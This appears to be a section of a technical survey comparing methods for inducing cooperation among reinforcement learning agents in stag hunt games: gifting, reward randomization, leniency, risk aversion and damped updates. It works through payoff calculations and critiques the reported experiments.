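Prosocial mixing is one of several ways to make joint hunting more likely, and most of the alternatives don't require the partner's reward. In the running example, the obstacle is the −4 payoff for hunting alone. Other methods try to compensate agents for that loss, remove it for part of training, give it less weight when agents update their estimates, or change how averse agents are to it. These methods differ in how many agents a designer has to control and in how the agents behave if a partner doesn't cooperate.

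### Gifts between agents

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev et al., 2021) lets selfish agents give away some of their reward. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give its partner a fixed amount γ. The partner gains exactly what the giver loses, so the gift doesn't change the pair's total reward.

In a one-shot game, a gift lowers the giver's payoff by γ and brings nothing back, so a selfish agent always does better by not giving. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifting neither adds nor removes pure-strategy equilibria. Any benefit must therefore arise while the agents are learning. In one run that began with frequent gifts, the agents gradually stopped giving and ended up hunting together.

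Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of gifting to reduced risk. They keep h = 2 and c = m = 1 from the running example and set the payoff for hunting alone at −2, −6 or −10. With a payoff of −6 and γ = 10, a lone hunter who receives a gift ends the round with 4. Had it foraged instead, it would have received the same gift and ended with 11. The difference is 7 with or without the gift, so receiving gifts cannot change which action has the higher average payoff.

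With exact gradients, the benefit seems to come from giving gifts. Under softmax, an action's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its payoff and the agent's average payoff. Giving lowers that average, so hunting without a gift and foraging without a gift both compare well with it, and the score of the more likely action rises more.

Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time and choose each of the other three combinations 20% of the time. Each faces a partner that hunts 60% of the time, so at a penalty of −6 hunting pays −1.2 on average and foraging pays 1. Excluding gifts received, each agent's average reward is −4.3. Its score for hunting without giving rises at a rate of 1.25 and its score for foraging without giving at 1.06, so hunting gains on foraging even though it pays less. When foraging is the likelier action, the same effect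 speeds up foraging, but most of those starting points would have led to foraging anyway.

Wang and colleagues computed exact gradients from a grid of starting policies and found that gifting helped at all three penalties, especially when gifts were large. They then trained deep Q-networks with γ = 10, running each setting 1,024 times. For comparison, the last column below shows values calculated assuming exact gradients and evenly spread starting points.

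| Payoff for hunting alone | Joint hunting without gifting | Joint hunting with gifting | Calculated for two agents with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% | 72% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% | 62% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% | 58% |

Gifting helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous. The small drop at −2 could be due to chance, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. They did not train prosocial agents, and the calculated column only roughly estimates how such agents would have done. For selfish agents, the same calculation gives 12.5%, 3.1% and 1.4%, which doesn't closely match the measured rates. Still, the gap between about 20% and about 60% is wide enough to suggest that mixing works better than gifting when a designer can apply it to both agents.

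Gifting also helped in groups where every agent plays with every other. It raised the rate of joint hunting from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four. In a game repeated for ten rounds, the rate rose from zero to 19.7%. The proof does not cover repeated games, where an agent could hunt only if it received a gift.

A transfer that depended on the outcome would reduce the risk directly. If a forager in the running example had to transfer 2.5 to an injured partner, both would end with −1.5, the value of each agent's objective under equal reward mixing. Agents cannot arrange this through gifting in a one-shot game, because they decide whether to give before they know what their partner has done.

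Wang and colleagues object that prosocial mixing requires a central authority that can force agents to be altruistic. The objection is fair if the plan is to make every agent prosocial, but a designer can also change only its own agent. Gifting is demanding too, because it requires an environment that lets agents transfer rewards.

### Training in an altered game first

Two agents that already hunt together have no reason to stop, even though their belief threshold is 5/6. A designer can therefore train them in an easier game and restore the original payoffs later. Tang and colleagues developed this idea as reward randomization, in which agents train in games with altered payoffs and then fine-tune in the original game.

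Their upper bound on how often policy gradient finds joint hunting shows why such help is needed. Suppose two selfish agents start with probabilities of hunting drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both start below p*, foraging has the higher expected payoff for each of them, so both hunt less and less. This happens with probability p*², so at most 1 − p*² of starting points can lead to joint hunting. In the running example, this limit is 31%, but it falls to 17% if the payoff for hunting alone is −9 and to 2% if it is −99.

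When both agents follow exact gradients in small, equal steps, changing the payoff for hunting alone from −4 to 0.5 raises the share of starting points that lead to joint hunting from 5.6% to 78%. Once both agents hunt more than five sixths of the time, the designer can restore the −4 payoff and they will keep hunting.

The designer doesn't need to know which payoff to change, and can instead draw all four payoffs of a symmetric game independently from the same continuous distribution. Hunting is dominant in a quarter of such games, and foraging is dominant in another quarter. In another quarter, joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, and by symmetry half of the starting points in these games lead to joint hunting. In the remaining quarter, the agents learn to choose different actions. The chance of joint hunting is therefore 3/8 per game. If the designer trains a new pair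 in each of ten random games, there is a 99% chance that at least one pair learns to hunt together. The designer can find that pair by testing all ten in the original game.

Changing the payoffs might also help agents that never discover joint hunting in a grid game. Unlike prosocial mixing, it could replace the penalty for stepping on the stag alone with a small reward. Both agents would then learn to approach the stag and would be more likely to meet there.

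Reward mixing can itself be a temporary change to the game. A designer could train two agents with α = 0.5 until both hunt stag reliably, then reduce α to zero. The agents would keep hunting together but, unlike permanently prosocial agents, would no longer sacrifice their own reward in a prisoner's dilemma.

However, an agent that has returned to its original objective has no added incentive to hunt with an unfamiliar partner. Suppose it hunts 95% of the time and meets a selfish learner that hunts half the time. Their hunting probabilities sum to 1.45, below the 1.67 that two selfish agents need, so exact gradient learning leads both to forage. If the first agent had kept α = 0.5, the required sum would be 1.25 and both would learn to hunt. Reward randomization is therefore best suited to a designer who controls every agent.

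### Discounting bad results

An agent can also become more willing to hunt stag by giving less weight to bad results, assuming that many of them come from a partner that is still exploring. Wang and colleagues cite Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), who used evolutionary game theory to study "leniency", an agent's tolerance of uncooperative actions by others. A related method, hysteretic Q-learning, uses a smaller learning rate for rewards that are lower than expected.

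In a one-round game, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what an action pays. After receiving reward r, it calculates the error δ = r − Q and updates the estimate by

Q ← Q + ηδ if δ ≥ 0,

Q ← Q + ρηδ if δ < 0,

where η is the learning rate and ρ lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary learner has ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.1, a disappointment changes the estimate a tenth as much as an equally large pleasant surprise.

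If the partner hunts with probability y, the estimates settle on average where they would for an ordinary learner whose partner hunted with probability

y′ = y / [y + ρ(1 − y)].

The agent hunts when y′ is at least p*. Leniency thus makes the partner seem more reliable, while prosocial mixing lowers the reliability an agent requires. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the agent prefers hunting if its partner hunts more than a third of the time. At ρ = 1/7, this threshold is 5/12, the same as for an agent with α = 0.5.

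In another form of leniency, the agent tries an action several times and counts only the best result. A partner that hunts half the time will hunt in at least one of three rounds with probability 7/8, which is above 5/6. Two untrained agents that count only the best of three results would therefore learn to hunt.

A lenient agent learns using only its own rewards, and a designer can make just one agent lenient. Leniency also avoids a weakness of prosocial mixing. In the prisoner's dilemma that Babes and colleagues used, defecting always earns a reward 1 higher than cooperating, so a lenient agent defects however reliable its partner seems. Leniency can also help in the penalty game, where mixing has no effect because both agents already share every reward.

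A lenient agent cannot tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Suppose some other prey yields 2 half the time and −4 otherwise, whatever the partner does. Its average payoff is −1, but at ρ = 0.1 the agent's estimate settles at about 1.45, so the agent prefers this prey to a guaranteed 1. Like a prosocial agent, a lenient agent will also keep hunting stag with a fixed partner that hunts stag too rarely for the hunt to be worthwhile.

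*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that hysteretic and optimistic methods help agents discover cooperation but not keep it when a partner remains unpredictable. The paper does not test these methods. The formula for y′ suggests that they do help agents keep cooperating when the unpredictability is steady, because a lenient agent keeps hunting after failures that would make an ordinary learner stop.

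### Attitudes to risk

Hunting is the risky choice, so an agent that dislikes variable rewards needs a more reliable partner. One standard way to represent such an agent is to replace its average reward with

−(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τR)],

where R is its reward, E denotes the average, and a larger τ means greater aversion to risk. As τ approaches zero, the expression approaches the ordinary average. In the running example, the belief threshold becomes

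p*(τ) = (1 − e^(−5τ)) / (1 − e^(−6τ)).

The threshold rises from 0.83 for a risk-neutral agent to 0.97 at τ = 0.5. Removing risk aversion lowers it only to 0.83, so foraging remains risk-dominant. Hunting would be the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage only if the agent sought risk, with τ below about −0.7.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses this measure in its grid stag hunt. Two agents move for 75 steps on a grid that has hares near their starting positions and stags in the corners. After picking up a stag or a hare, they meet to receive their payoffs, then start again. The algorithm estimates both players' payoffs for every combination of actions and solves for the two policies together, so a designer has to control both agents.

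Pairs settled on hares when τ was 0.05 or lower and on stags when it was 0.5 or higher. In the experiments, a lower τ means more risk aversion, which is the opposite of the paper's definition. Training used only one random seed, so the results may partly reflect chance.

The payoffs made this game unusually sensitive to risk aversion. For a single encounter, risk aversion raises the threshold from one half to 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)), so any aversion makes the hare risk-dominant. Risk-neutral agents and agents that solved for a Nash equilibrium at each step also learned to take stags. The experiment therefore indicates that strong risk aversion can prevent cooperation, but not that changing a risk-neutral agent's attitude to risk would help it cooperate.

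Lowering risk aversion also makes agents more dependent on their partners. In Overcooked, a game about preparing and delivering soup, the experimenters replaced a partner's action with a fixed one 30% of the time. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their returns, while risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept under 40%.

A human partner may be harder to persuade to hunt than a risk-neutral program. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, model people with prospect theory, in which losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains and each further unit of gain or loss matters slightly less. In one version of their model, people compare rewards with an average of what they have recently received. Someone who has been foraging in the running example would see joint hunting as a gain of 1 and hunting alone as a loss of 5. If we ignore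 the theory's adjustment of probabilities, that person would hunt only if the partner were at least 90% likely to do so.

### Damping updates instead of penalizing risk

Ganguly and colleagues agree that aversion to variable returns makes cooperation harder, and propose making an agent cautious about its updates instead. Their agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts. After each round in which it hunts, it multiplies the update to its policy by

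f = 1 / [1 + d·p̂(1 − p̂)],

where d sets the strength of the damping. The factor is smallest when the partner is least predictable. Updates after foraging stay at full strength.

Ganguly and colleagues claim to prove that damping lowers the belief threshold in any symmetric coordination game. Whether it does depends on the agent's baseline b, the average past reward with which it compares each new one. If hunting pays Q on average and foraging pays 1, the agent becomes more likely to hunt when

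f(Q − b) > 1 − b.

Suppose an agent in the running example has been hunting successfully, so its baseline is 2, but its partner now hunts only 80% of the time. Hunting then pays 0.8 and foraging pays 1, so an undamped agent would start to forage more. With d = 2, f is 0.76, and the agent keeps hunting because 0.76 × (0.8 − 2) = −0.91 is greater than 1 − 2 = −1. But if repeated injuries have lowered the baseline to −1, damping can push the agent toward foraging even when hunting pays more, as it does at 1.1 with a partner that hunts 85% of the time. If the baseline always matched the agent's current average reward, damping would change only the speed of learning. The method can therefore help a pair keep hunting for a while, but it gives untrained agents no added incentive to start.

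Ganguly and colleagues also make an arithmetic error in predicting the size of the effect. For a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for joint hunting, 2 for foraging and −5 for hunting alone, they predict that damping with d = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, but their formula gives about 0.68.

In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes with a partner that did not learn and drew a new random probability of hunting at every step. With further noise added to the partner's strategy, the agent with d = 1, which damped its updates after hunting, hunted more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for an ordinary PPO agent. An agent with d = −1, which amplified those updates, hunted about 10% of the time.

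More hunting was not necessarily better in this experiment. The partner's random draws made it hunt about half the time on average. If the payoffs were 5, 2 and −5, always hunting would have earned the agent 0 per round and always foraging would have earned it 2. Damping may have made the agent keep hunting with a partner that could never learn to reciprocate. Ganguly and colleagues also claim that prosocial agents lose cooperation under severe partner noise, but report no results for such agents.

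### How the methods compare

None of these experiments compares its method directly with prosocial mixing. The table lists what each method requires and the main evidence for it in stag hunts.

| Method | What changes | Agents the designer must control | Information or access needed | Evidence in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial mixing | The agent's objective | One, though two are more reliable | The partner's reward | More joint hunting in matrix and grid games; one agent helped little in Markov Stag Hunt |
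| Gifting | The available actions | All had the option in the experiments | A way to transfer rewards | Joint hunting rose from 0% to 19% of runs at the highest risk, with no gain at the lowest |
| Reward randomization | The payoffs during early training | All | Control over training rewards | Calculated 3/8 chance of joint hunting per random game |
| Lenient learning | The weight on disappointing rewards | One | The agent's own reward | Calculated threshold of 1/3 instead of 5/6 at ρ = 0.1 |
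| Lower risk aversion | The value of uncertain rewards | Both in the grid experiment | Estimates of both players' payoffs in the grid experiment | Stags at low aversion and hares at high aversion, from one seed |
| Damped updates | The size of updates after hunting | One | The partner's actions | Over 92% hunting, against about 75% for PPO, with a partner that did not learn |
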